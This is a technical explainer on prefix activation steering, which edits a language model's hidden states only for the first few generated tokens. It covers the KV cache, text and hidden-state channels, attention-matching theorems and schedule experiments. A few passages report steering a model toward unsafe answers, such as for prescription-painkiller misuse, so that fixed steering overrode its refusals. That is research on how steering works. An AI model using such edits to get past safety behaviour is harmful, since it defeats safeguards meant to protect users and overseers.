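# Steering only the first generated tokens of a language model: does the model's own text carry the concept onward?

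## What it means to steer only the start of an answer

Activation steering controls a language model by changing the numbers it computes while it writes, rather than its instructions or trained weights. A developer who wants politer answers looks for a direction in the model's internal states that is associated with politeness, and adds it to those states as the model writes. Most methods repeat the addition at every word. Opening-only steering stops after the first few words, or even before the first one, and the model generates the rest without steering. The idea is plausible because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so an answer that opens politely may stay polite. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and what it stores along the way.

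### Generation, hidden states and the KV cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds, and the input to each round is the user's prompt followed by all the tokens generated so far.

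Inside the model each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the model revises layer by layer. In GPT-2-XL, an older model common in early steering work, the list has 1,600 entries. The bottom layer starts from a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds two things to it. The notation here follows Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, the paper that gave opening-only steering the name Prefix Steering. For the token at position i:

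h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

next hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at position i into probabilities for the token at position i + 1.

Attention works by matching. From the hidden state of the current token a layer computes a query, q. From every token up to and including the current one it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The query and the keys settle how much each token counts, and the result is a weighted average of the values:

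aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d), output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key. A token whose key lines up with the query receives a large weight, so its value makes up much of the attention output for the current token. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads.

A token cannot draw on later tokens, so its keys and values never need revising once the model has computed them. The model stores them in the KV cache, which lets it attend to all the earlier text without processing that text again for each new token (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*). In an unsteered model, the text determines everything in the cache, because running the same tokens through the same model yields the same keys and values. Once the model is steered, the cache also depends on the steering.

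### The steering vector and its schedule

The usual recipe for a steering vector needs two sets of examples, one that shows a concept and one that lacks it. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the hidden states at a chosen layer and token position, and averages within each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, which Zhu and Zhu also scale to length one:

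r = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The subtraction relies on a hidden state being roughly a sum of many directions, each representing a feature of the text. If the two sets of examples differ in politeness but are alike on average in everything else, the other features cancel. Imperfectly matched examples leave some of those features in the vector, and methods differ in how they deal with this. For most of their concepts, Zhu and Zhu took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and recorded the hidden state at the final prompt token. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, averaged over all the tokens of short passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, then removed from the vector the ten directions along which neutral passages vary most.

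Steering itself is a single addition at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + c·r

The number c is the strength. A negative c weakens the concept, and c = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Strengths can be very large. Zhu and Zhu tried vectors from 0.01 to 10 times as long as a typical hidden state at the layer.

A steering schedule makes the strength depend on position. Let t = 0 stand for the final token of the prompt and t = 1, 2, 3 and so on for the generated tokens. Opening-only steering with span k then has

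cₜ = c₀ for t < k, and cₜ = 0 from t = k onward.

Constant steering keeps the strength at c₀ throughout. Fading schedules fall between constant steering and steering only the first tokens. A linear schedule, cₜ = c₀·max(1 − t/K, 0), reaches zero at position K, while an exponential one, cₜ = c₀·exp(−t/τ), never reaches zero. The table gives the strength as a share of c₀. Zhu and Zhu used τ = 128, while K = 256 is only an illustration.

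| Schedule | t = 0 | t = 4 | t = 128 | t = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening-only, k = 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, K = 256 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exponential, τ = 128 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

With k = 1, the edit adds the vector only at the final prompt token. The model predicts the first generated token from the hidden state at that position, so the added vector passes through the remaining layers and changes the probabilities for that token. With k = 5, the edit covers the final prompt token and the first four generated tokens, and directly affects the choice of the first five words or word pieces.

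The same value of c can produce different amounts of steering depending on which tokens are edited. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four placements from earlier research and sets a separate maximum strength for each, because the strength at which the text becomes corrupted depends on the placement. For a Gemma model, the maximum was 50 when only the last prompt token was edited, 50 when all the output tokens but none of the prompt were edited, 5 for every prompt token, and 3 for the prompt and output together. For a LLaMA model, the maximums were 80, 80, 5 and 3. Editing every output token had the same maximum as editing a single prompt token, so the number of edited positions does not by itself predict how much steering a model tolerates. Comparing a short schedule with a long one at the same c may therefore mostly measure these differences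 in tolerance.

### What is left behind when the edit stops

Zhu and Zhu give the example of a request for the synthesis steps of a dangerous drug. They steered the final prompt token toward safe behaviour and then switched steering off. The model's first word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse. Steering was off by the second word, so something already in place must have kept the refusal going, and there are two candidates.

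One way steering can affect the rest of an answer is through the words the model wrote while steered. Once "Sorry" is part of the input, a model trained on a lot of human text and many refusals will tend to continue it as a refusal, whether or not steering produced it. This part of the steering effect is the text channel.

The other candidate is the cache. Suppose that the model has 32 layers and that the edit changes the final prompt token's hidden state as it enters layer 16. The keys and values for that token are unchanged in layers 1 to 15, but layers 16 to 32 compute theirs from the altered state. When the model then processes "Sorry" with steering off, attention in those upper layers reads the altered entries. This changes the hidden state of "Sorry", and therefore its own keys and values from layer 17 upward. The next token reads both sets of altered entries. Belitsky and colleagues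 describe this as an edit that spreads vertically, through the later layers, and horizontally, into future tokens. The hidden-state channel is the part of the effect that travels this way when the words are held fixed.

The two routes enter the model at different layers. A changed word enters at the input and can affect every layer, whereas an altered cache entry, if the words stay the same, affects later tokens only from the edited layer upward.

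In ordinary generation both channels are open at once, and watching the output cannot tell them apart. What separates them is a clean re-reading: take the words written under steering and process them again from the start with steering off. The words survive and the altered cache entries do not. Write M(words, cache) for any measure of how strongly the concept shows in what the model does next. Then:

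- text channel = M(steered words, clean cache) − M(unsteered words, clean cache)
- hidden-state channel = M(steered words, edited cache) − M(steered words, clean cache)

The two add up to the whole effect. The terms come from Berg and Kaiser, who steered a model while it wrote about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched steering off and asked it to choose between them. Their M is the difference in log-probability between the two zones' names.

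If an edited cache matters more when the words already lean toward the concept, this way of dividing the effect counts that joint effect as part of the hidden-state channel alone. To avoid this, Berg and Kaiser ran a second design in which the model wrote everything unsteered and only the cache differed between conditions. Published measurements of the hidden-state channel disagree. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, reports that edited states in the cache changed later tokens very little, while Berg and Kaiser found a clear effect on choice in five of seven models.

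Zhu and Zhu name two possible explanations for their results, a lasting "latent or belief-like state" inside the model and the generated tokens acting as context, but say that their behavioural experiments do not distinguish them. These explanations do not match the two channels exactly, because a model might well form a lasting internal state just by reading its own apology. If a clean re-reading of the words rebuilds that state, it belongs to the text channel, however belief-like it may be.

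One can also steer by editing only the cache. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt normally, then add vectors once to the stored keys and values of a single token at every layer. They must first append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt. Otherwise the model would already have computed its prediction for the first word before the cache changed. This method still does not isolate the hidden-state channel, because once the altered cache changes a single word of the answer, the text channel also carries part of the effect.

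### Early short edits and the move to constant steering

Researchers were editing only a few token positions before it became common to steer every token. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which takes a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the hidden states of the second from those of the first, position by position. This gives one vector per token position, and the method adds these vectors to the opening positions of the user's prompt at one layer. When the pair is "weddings" and a blank prompt, the edit covers roughly the first word of the user's prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions were then about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

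When the prompt is longer than the strip, the model predicts the first word of the completion from an unedited token. The prompt's words are the same with and without steering, so the concept can only have reached that prediction through altered hidden states at earlier positions. Activation Addition is thus early evidence that the hidden-state channel can carry a concept across at least a few tokens. It is weaker evidence about small edits, because the vectors were very large. Turner and colleagues estimate that their anger vector, at the strength they used, was nearly ten times as long as the hidden states it was added to. After the first generated word, the text channel could also carry the concept, and they did not try to separate the two channels.

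Turner and colleagues also found that editing later positions in the prompt gave stronger steering, but editing the last position reliably broke the output's syntax. They suggest this may be because the model then had no chance to integrate the addition through attention. Prefix Steering begins at that last position. The size of the early vectors may explain part of the discrepancy, and so may the difference between a vector from one pair of prompts and an average over a hundred examples per side, but no experiment described here tests either explanation.

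Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) also made their edit at the final prompt token, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They were studying how a model picks up a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from examples in its prompt. They found a small set of attention heads that carry information about the task (ten in GPT-J), averaged each head's output over many prompts, and summed the averages into one "function vector". Adding this vector at the final token of a prompt with no examples raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These accuracies cover only the questions that the model answers correctly when its prompt includes ten examples.

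A single edit at one step was therefore enough to trigger a task. But most answers in these tests are one word long, so the edit's effect had little need to last beyond that step. For completions in running prose, Todd and colleagues added the vector at the final prompt token and again at every later prediction, so those trials do not test whether the effect of a single addition would have lasted.

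In the same year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) also steered by adding a vector in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, but they added it at every position after the user's prompt. They also averaged the vector over hundreds of contrasting pairs, where Activation Addition had used one. They used more pairs to reduce noise in the vector, a reason that has no bearing on how long the steering should last. By 2025, Belitsky and colleagues were describing activation steering as typically needing an intervention at every step of generation.

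In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu returned to the short edit, using the kind of vectors others had applied throughout the answer. They report that steering one to five positions often keeps much of the effect of constant steering. They also point to work by Bao and colleagues from earlier that year, which trains steering vectors specifically for use on a few prompt tokens.

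## Theory: how an edit that has stopped can still affect later words

The theoretical argument for the text channel is based on probability and applies to any model that generates one token at a time. The argument for the hidden-state channel comes from how attention combines stored keys and values.

### How an opening changes the odds

A language model gives a whole answer a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, …, y_T:

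P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Opening-only steering with span k changes the first k factors. If the cache is clean, the remaining factors are those of the unsteered model, and steering can affect them only through the first k words. Let p(o) be the probability that the unsteered model opens its answer with the words o, and q(o) the probability that the steered model does. Let g(o) be the share of answers that show the concept when the unsteered model continues from o. Then, summing over all possible openings,

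text channel = Σ [q(o) − p(o)] · g(o)

In a simplified case, every answer opens with either "Sorry" or "Here", and steering raises the probability of "Sorry" from 5% to 90%. If 95% of the answers that start with "Sorry" are refusals, compared with 3% of those that start with "Here", the edit adds 78 percentage points to the refusal rate. If the two figures are 10% and 7%, the edit adds less than three points, even though its effect on the first word is the same.

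Bayes' rule shows what makes g(o) large:

odds of the concept after o = prior odds × P(o | concept) / P(o | no concept)

The prior odds are the odds that an unsteered answer to this prompt shows the concept. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often answers with the concept open this way as answers without it. If 100 of 10,000 unsteered answers show the concept, the prior odds are 1 to 99. An opening that begins 50 of those 100 answers and only 5 of the other 9,900 has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, and 50 of the 55 answers that begin with it, or 91%, show the concept. An opening that begins 2 of the 100 and 99 of the 9,900 has a ratio of 2, and only 2% of the answers that begin with it show the concept. So an opening commits an answer to the concept only if its words are strong evidence of the concept.

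Some prompts need stronger evidence than others. The table shows the probability of the concept after the opening for two prompts, one where that probability starts at 1% and one where it starts at 10%.

| Likelihood ratio of the opening | Concept starts at 1% | Concept starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

An opening with a ratio of 10 leaves the concept unlikely on one prompt but makes it more likely than not on the other. The same short edit could therefore work on some prompts and fail on others, even if it controls the first words equally well on all of them.

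The ratios of successive words multiply, as long as each is computed given the words before it. Five words with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 1,024, about the same as one very telling word. This is a reason to steer five positions instead of one, but the gain can be small. After "Thank", nearly any writer continues with "you", whether the rest of the text is polite or sarcastic, so "you" has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the product.

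This arithmetic only counts which of the model's possible answers begin in a certain way, so it doesn't require the network to perform Bayesian inference. It also doesn't explain why openings should be strong evidence, or how a model continues from an opening that it would almost never have written without steering.

### Why a model keeps to the concept of its opening

One explanation goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie and colleagues trace it to the coherence of training documents. A page that starts as a recipe usually continues as one, so to predict the page well, a model has to infer from the words so far a hidden concept that governs the whole document. They trained small networks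 on an artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and in-context learning emerged. The same kind of inference would make a model that has started an apology continue it, even after the steering stops.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, use a similar picture to ask when during generation an outcome becomes settled. They treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs, or safe and unsafe replies. In their test, they delete the end of a finished story about a cat and let the model rewrite it. If the cut is short, the new ending will still be about a cat, but if it removes the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog. A critical window is the short stretch of generation in which the model narrows from a larger group of outputs to a smaller one, such as from stories about either animal to stories about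 cats.

How far an opening settles the matter depends on how differently the groups begin. Suppose half of a model's answers show the concept, and take an opening at random from that half. An inequality that Li and colleagues use in their analysis limits the average probability that the answer nevertheless belongs to the other half:

average remaining doubt ≤ ½ · √(1 − D²)

D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two halves give to any set of openings. When D = 0, the halves have the same distribution of openings and the limit is 50%. The limit falls to 30% at D = 0.8 and 7% at D = 0.99. Refusals and compliant answers probably begin very differently, but correct and incorrect solutions to a maths problem may begin with the same sentence. In that case, the choice of opening words can do little to determine which one the model will write.

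The critical window can also come late. Li and colleagues found critical windows in three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven maths and reasoning benchmarks, often where the model made an important mistake. An edit that ends before the window can affect the outcome only indirectly.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, brought steering into the same framework and tested it on a real model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in the manner of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the persona. They repeated this at different steering strengths and fitted one equation to the results:

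log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the starting log odds, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. Steering shifts the prior, examples add evidence, and their effects add in log odds. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average across five personas.

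The equation suggests that when steering stops, the term a·m disappears, unless altered cache entries preserve part of it. Without that term, only the evidence in the context can make up for a low b. Constant steering keeps a·m throughout the answer, so it can sustain a concept that the text alone would not. These predictions are an extrapolation, because Bigelow and colleagues measured one yes-or-no answer at a time and supplied the examples themselves. The equation also failed at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

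Context can outweigh even a prior that training has deliberately lowered. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula with separate terms for the prior, the efficiency of learning and the probability of each example. On models trained to follow instructions, the formula accurately predicted when examples in the prompt would bring back behaviour that training had suppressed.

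### Where a real network departs from the simple model

The odds calculation treats the opening as evidence about what kind of answer is under way. If steering makes a model begin with "Sorry" on nearly every prompt, an observer who knew about the edit would learn almost nothing from that word about what kind of answer the prompt called for. But once steering stops, the model still continues the opening as a refusal. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this problem in sequence models that act in an environment, where an agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task", and proposes ways to train it out. The same mistake is useful for opening-only steering, because the text channel depends on it.

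Evidence also adds up more slowly than in the simple model. In the equation of Bigelow and colleagues, N examples count as N^(1−α), so each new one adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the five words with a ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of about 22 instead of 1,024, and a concept that started at a probability of 1% would end at 18% instead of 91%. Bigelow and colleagues counted whole question-and-answer pairs, so the discount for single words could be quite different. If it is similar, a long run of mildly polite words raises the concept's probability less than a single word that almost never occurs outside polite answers.

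A network might also predict from only the most probable concept, as though it were certain, instead of weighing several. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises this possibility and calls it model selection. In the simple model, a concept with 60% probability after the opening determines about 60% of answers. Under model selection, it determines all of them, and a concept with 40% probability determines none. A small increase in steering strength could then take a prompt from no effect to a full effect.

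The simple model also assumes that the concept stays fixed while the language model writes. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested an assumption of this kind by showing language models 50 flips of a biased coin and letting them generate more. A Bayesian reasoner that believes in one fixed coin will, averaged over many runs, predict the same probability of heads for the last generated flip as for the first. Most of the models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, but deviations were more frequent over 100, and the predictions drifted as the models conditioned on more of their own output.

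This result is more relevant to steering than the good fit in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, because a steered answer also consists largely of the model's own output. It suggests that the tone set by an opening could drift over a long answer even if nothing in the prompt works against it. But the models tested range only from GPT-3 and Llama 2 to GPT-4, and the data were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Falck and colleagues also point out that small departures from the pattern accumulate. If a model has a probability ε of departing at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is 95% for ε = 1% and m = 300. Whether a departure matters depends on whether the model then returns to the pattern, which the formula does not cover.

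### How an edited token can stand in for a prompt

The cases so far have a clean cache, so they leave out the hidden-state channel. An instruction given once in a prompt can affect a whole answer because its keys and values stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. Zhu and Zhu ask whether changing an existing token's hidden state can have the same effect on attention as adding a token to the prompt.

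Their analysis covers one attention head at one layer. The head has three fixed matrices, which turn hidden states into queries, keys and values:

q = W_Q h, kⱼ = W_K hⱼ, vⱼ = W_V hⱼ

Here h is the hidden state of the token that is reading the context. Let n be the last token of the input and p an extra prompt token placed after it. Their weights, before the head divides by the total, are aₙ and aₚ. Together the two tokens add aₙ + aₚ to the sum of the weights and aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ to the weighted sum of the values. Now remove p and add a vector r to the hidden state of n. If the edited token contributes the same two amounts as the pair did, the head's output is identical. This requires

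- new weight = aₙ + aₚ
- new value = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

Suppose aₙ = 1 and aₚ = 3. The edited token then needs a weight of 4 and a value equal to one quarter of vₙ plus three quarters of vₚ. Moving its hidden state three quarters of the way from hₙ to hₚ produces that value, because values are a linear function of hidden states. The head gets the weight by exponentiating the token's attention score, q·k/√d. The move raises this score by ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82, but a weight of 4 requires an increase of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the score is still about 0.56 too low.

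To supply the rest, the construction uses a direction z that changes the token's key but leaves its value alone. In symbols, W_V z = 0 and q·W_K z ≠ 0. The complete edit is

r = w(hₚ − hₙ) + s·z, where w = aₚ / (aₙ + aₚ)

and s is whatever multiple of z closes the gap in the score. Theorem 1 states that if such a z exists, an edit exists that matches the prompted output exactly. The condition is mild. If hidden states have 1,600 entries and the head's values have 64, at least 1,536 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them needs to affect the score.

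This r works for one reading token, but later tokens have different hidden states and so different queries. Zhu and Zhu's Lemma 1 describes which changes in the query preserve the match. The match depends on how the weight on the prompt token compares with the weight on token n, and on how the weight on token n after the edit compares with its weight before. A new query q′ leaves both comparisons unchanged if q′ − q is perpendicular to the vectors W_K(hₚ − hₙ) and W_K r. In a head with 128-entry keys, the query can therefore change in at least 126 independent directions while preserving the match.

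For other queries, Lemma 2 limits the error. Let ρ be the distance from the new query to the set of queries that preserve the match. Then

error ≤ V · (2‖kₚ − kₙ‖ + ‖W_K r‖) · ρ / (4√d)

where V is the largest distance between any two of the original values. The error can never exceed V, however far the query moves. The limit grows in proportion to ρ, so a token that reads the context in nearly the same way as the reference token receives nearly the same information from the edited token as it would have received from the prompt. The lemma gives no indication of how far real queries move as an answer goes on. Nor does a large error mean that the concept has vanished, since it only means that the edit no longer imitates this particular prompt.

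### Why more tokens make the match harder to keep

Theorem 2 extends the construction to a prompt of m tokens, with the same vector r added to k existing tokens, which may include words the model has already generated. An exact match is again possible for one reading token, but the conditions for keeping it are stricter. The relative weights of all k + m tokens must stay fixed, and every difference between two of their keys can add a direction in which the query must not change.

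By Zhu and Zhu's Lemma 3, the query must avoid at most one direction for each steered token and each prompt token. With 128-entry keys, four steered tokens and a four-token prompt, at least 120 directions remain free. With 100 steered tokens and a 30-token prompt, there may be none. Steering more positions with one shared vector therefore does not make the imitation of a prompt more robust, and may make it less robust. This supports short edits only insofar as the goal is to imitate a prompt. An edit that matches no prompt could still produce strong control.

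Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples. In their text, they describe the results as trends, without giving numbers. The number of free directions fell as they added either prompt tokens or steered tokens. They then used a four-token prompt, steered one input token and three generated tokens, and fitted a vector that approximately matched the prompted output for a reference query. When they shifted the query artificially, the error was very small for queries that stayed in the matching set and increased with distance from it. The theory leaves out two parts of the real attention computation, the normalisation of hidden states and the encoding of token positions. The measurements include both, so the geometric picture holds at least when those two parts are present.

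In a further test they varied the number of tokens directly. They lengthened the prompt while steering only the last input token, and then kept the prompt at one token while steering more and more positions. The mismatch between the prompted and the steered output tended to grow in both cases.

The edit in Theorem 1 depends on a specific prompt, context and reading token, whereas ordinary steering vectors are averages over many examples. To compare the two, Zhu and Zhu solved for an edit that would reproduce a safety instruction's effect on the first generated token across all heads. This edit had positive cosine similarity with the ordinary safety vector at every layer they evaluated. They call the two directions "highly correlated" in the main text but describe "partial directional alignment" in the appendix. The appendix's weaker description fits the evidence better, because two vectors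 with positive cosine similarity can still point in mostly different directions.

### Exchanging many weak edits for one strong edit

A short edit might also make up for its length with strength. Compare adding λr at every position in a set with adding βr at only one of them. If the attention weights stay the same, the first adds to the head's output λ times the total attention on the set times W_V r. The second adds β times the attention on the one position times W_V r. Setting the two equal gives the formula in Zhu and Zhu's Lemma 5:

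β* = λ × (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the one position)

Suppose λ = 0.1, the steered positions together receive half of the reading token's attention, and the single position receives 0.05 of it. Then β* = 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 1, so the single edit has to be ten times as strong as each edit it replaces. If k positions receive equal attention, β* = kλ. A position that receives most of the attention needs a much smaller increase.

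In reality the edit also changes the keys, and therefore the weights. Let c be the change in attention score that adding r once would cause, and V again the largest distance between two original values. The remaining error is at most

(|c| / 4) · [V(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²)‖W_V r‖]

If r does not change the score, c is zero and the exchange is exact. Otherwise, the β² term can make the limit much looser when a single edit replaces many. In the example, β² is 100 times λ².

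Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on OLMo 3 7B by steering 128 positions at λ = 0.1 and looking for the single-position edit that came closest to the same attention output. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted β* gave the smallest average error over 100 examples. The formula therefore works as an approximation for attention outputs, but it does not give one strength for a whole answer. If a later token still gives half its attention to the steered positions but only 0.01 of it to the single one, β* rises from 1 to 5. Zhu and Zhu chose the strengths for their behavioural experiments by trial, partly because an edit that closely matched constant steering might also damage the model's other abilities as constant steering does.

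### What the attention results leave open

An edit that makes one head match a prompt may not make the others match it, even within a single layer, because all the heads in a layer read the same edited hidden state. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads in which a suitable edit exists for each head separately, but no single edit works for both. Matching both outputs would require the edited token to have the same value in each head, but the output then always stays below 0.37 in size, while the prompt produces 0.42. In another example, the heads' errors cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so the layer can match a prompt even though its individual heads do not.

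The theorems also assume that all the hidden states at the layer are fixed. In a running model, an edit at one layer changes the states at every layer above it. Zhu and Zhu suggest looking for a separate matching vector at each layer, but they do not prove that this would make the whole model behave as if it had received the prompt.

The analysis compares the attention outputs of the prompted and steered models when both have generated the same words, so it covers only the hidden-state channel. It shows that an edited token can supply later tokens with the kind of information a prompt supplies, but it does not estimate how much of the steering effect travels this way. In free generation, the two models may generate different words at any step. The theorems do not establish that the models remain equivalent once their texts differ.

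## Experiments that compare opening-only, fading and constant steering

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) made an early comparison of steering schedules in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They tried to change the language, safety and formality of answers from Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Under the shortest schedule, which edited only the step that produces the first token, the model mostly went on to answer as it would have without steering.

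### One edited step against all of them

Scalena and colleagues made their vectors from 30 pairs of prompts. Each prompt contained four questions with answers, followed by a question for the model. The four answers had the target property, such as being in Italian, in only one prompt of each pair. As the model answered, the researchers recorded the output of every attention head at each generation step. For each step i, they averaged the outputs over the 30 prompts with the property and subtracted the average over the 30 without it, which gave a vector Δᵢ. To steer the model, they gave it a question with no examples and added αᵢΔᵢ to the head outputs at step i. A strength αᵢ of 1 adds the average difference that the examples had made.

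They compared three schedules, where c is the starting strength and M the number of generation steps:

- Start: α₁ = c, and αᵢ = 0 for every later step
- Fixed: αᵢ = c at every step
- Dim: αᵢ = c · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

Step 1 takes place at the final prompt token, so Start is opening-only steering with a span of one. Fixed is constant steering. Dim's strength falls linearly and reaches zero only at the last step, so it is still at half strength at step 16 of a 31-token answer.

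The researchers tried strengths from −1 to 4 and scored the answers with classifiers. They used a language detector to estimate the probability that an answer was in the target language, Llama Guard 2 (a model trained to recognise unsafe content) to assess safety, and another classifier to assess formality.

Start did worse than the other schedules on every property except safety and formality. Mistral's answers are mostly safe and formal without any steering, so high scores on those two properties don't show that Start had an effect. Start had almost no effect on language, where the default is English. Fixed gave strong control, and the Romance languages needed only a low strength, but high strengths turned the text into nonsense. Dim kept that control and did less damage than Fixed at the same strength, although high strengths still did damage on safety and formality.

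### "Due to the arid climate"

One test question asked for two types of desert biomes. An Italian answer would begin "Due tipi di biomi desertici", where *due* means "two". Under Start, the model wrote "Due" but then switched to English: "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". The edit had produced the right first word, but "due" is also an English word, and the model continued it as one once the steering stopped.

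In the odds calculation, "Due" is weak evidence of an Italian answer, especially after an English question. "Due tipi di" would have been very strong evidence. The hidden-state channel could also have influenced later tokens, but it did not keep the answer in Italian either.

Scalena and colleagues report perplexities for this example, and their appendix gives a second set for the same question. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The figures below are increases over the model's perplexity with the Italian examples in its prompt.

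| Schedule | Answer | Increase, main text | Increase, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, c = 1 | English after "Due" | 26.75 | 24.51 |
| Fixed, c = 1 | Italian | 2.57 | 1.13 |
| Dim, c = 1 | Italian | 2.33 | 1.29 |
| Fixed, c = 4 | Italian words without sense | 5.09 | 3.85 |

Start's answer is good English despite its high value on this measure. The paper's formula measures how well the steered model predicts the answer that the model wrote with Italian examples in its prompt. A model that has gone back to English predicts Italian text badly, however fluent it is. This explains why the nonsense at c = 4 scores far better than Start, and why steering away from Italian, at c = −1, gives an increase of more than 196,000. Because the measure mixes fluency with control, Start's high value mainly shows again that the model did not stay in Italian. The small advantage of Dim over Fixed also reverses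 between the two sets of figures.

The appendix shows that steering a single step was sometimes enough. On the same question, Start at strengths of 1.5 and 2 produced answers in French and in Spanish. The Spanish answers opened with "Dos tipos de biomas". Italian failed at every strength from 1 to 4, and Chinese failed at all three strengths shown for Start. These are single examples, and the French and Spanish successes must be unusual given how poorly Start did on language overall. But they suggest that the outcome depends partly on which first word the edit produces.

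In other examples in the appendix, the opening changed but the answer did not. Asked about misusing a prescription painkiller, the unsteered model said that it could not answer. Steering toward unsafe answers with Start changed the opening to "To answer your question directly, it is important to note" at all five strengths from 1 to 4, but Llama Guard still rated every answer as safe. Fixed and Dim produced unsafe answers at the same strengths. An opening that promises to answer directly can evidently lead to a warning as easily as to instructions. Steering one token more strongly also does not reliably give more control. In a test of informal wording, Start at c = 1 made the model begin "Wanna go somewhere with ya?" and the answer stayed informal, but at 1.5 the model opened politely and the classifier judged the answer formal.

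### Setting the strength from the model's own predictions

Scalena and colleagues suspected that Fixed and Dim damaged the text by continuing to push after the answer already had the property. They therefore designed a rule, called Dynamic Activation Composition or Dyn, that chooses a new strength at each step:

1. Take the question and the words generated so far, and compute the probabilities of the next token without steering (p) and with steering at strength 2 (p′).
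2. From each distribution, keep the most probable tokens up to a set share of the total probability, and pool the two lists. The share was 0.4 in the main comparison.
3. Rescale both distributions so that each adds up to one over the pooled tokens.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions differ, and use it as the strength, with a ceiling of 2.

In symbols,

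αᵢ = min( Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / p′(w)], 2 )

where the sum runs over the pooled tokens w. Suppose that only "Two" and "Due" remain in the pool before the first word. The unsteered model gives them 95% and 5%, and the steered model gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 0.9 · ln 19, or about 2.65, so the rule applies the maximum strength of 2. Three Italian words later, the unsteered model might give 90% to the natural next Italian word and 10% to an alternative, while the steered model gives 95% and 5%. The divergence is now about 0.02, and steering all but stops.

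Scalena and colleagues tested the rule on pairs of properties, combining a language with either unsafe or informal answers. In most cases the rule gave the best balance between control and their perplexity measure. The steering strength generally fell sharply after the first few tokens. For language, it dropped once the model had written a few complete words in the target language, and for unsafe answers, it dropped once the model had begun to comply with the request.

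This result suggests that steering is needed only at the beginning, but Start failed because it steered just one token, while Dyn steered several. With Start, the model had only "Due" to keep it in Italian, whereas Dyn was still steering when the model chose the next word. After "Due tipi", an English continuation is very unlikely. Strength does not explain the difference in this example, because Start also failed in Italian at a strength of 2, the most that Dyn can apply.

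Steering several opening tokens may therefore be enough where steering one is not. Scalena and colleagues did not test this directly, since none of their schedules stopped after three or five steps. Dyn can also resume steering later in the answer. Their colour-coded examples show isolated bursts, mainly at tokens closely tied to the property, which a short opening edit would omit. In one French example, Dyn also steered too little at the start. With the probability share set to 0.95, the pool contained many tokens that neither version of the model was likely to choose, so the divergence was low and the model answered in English.

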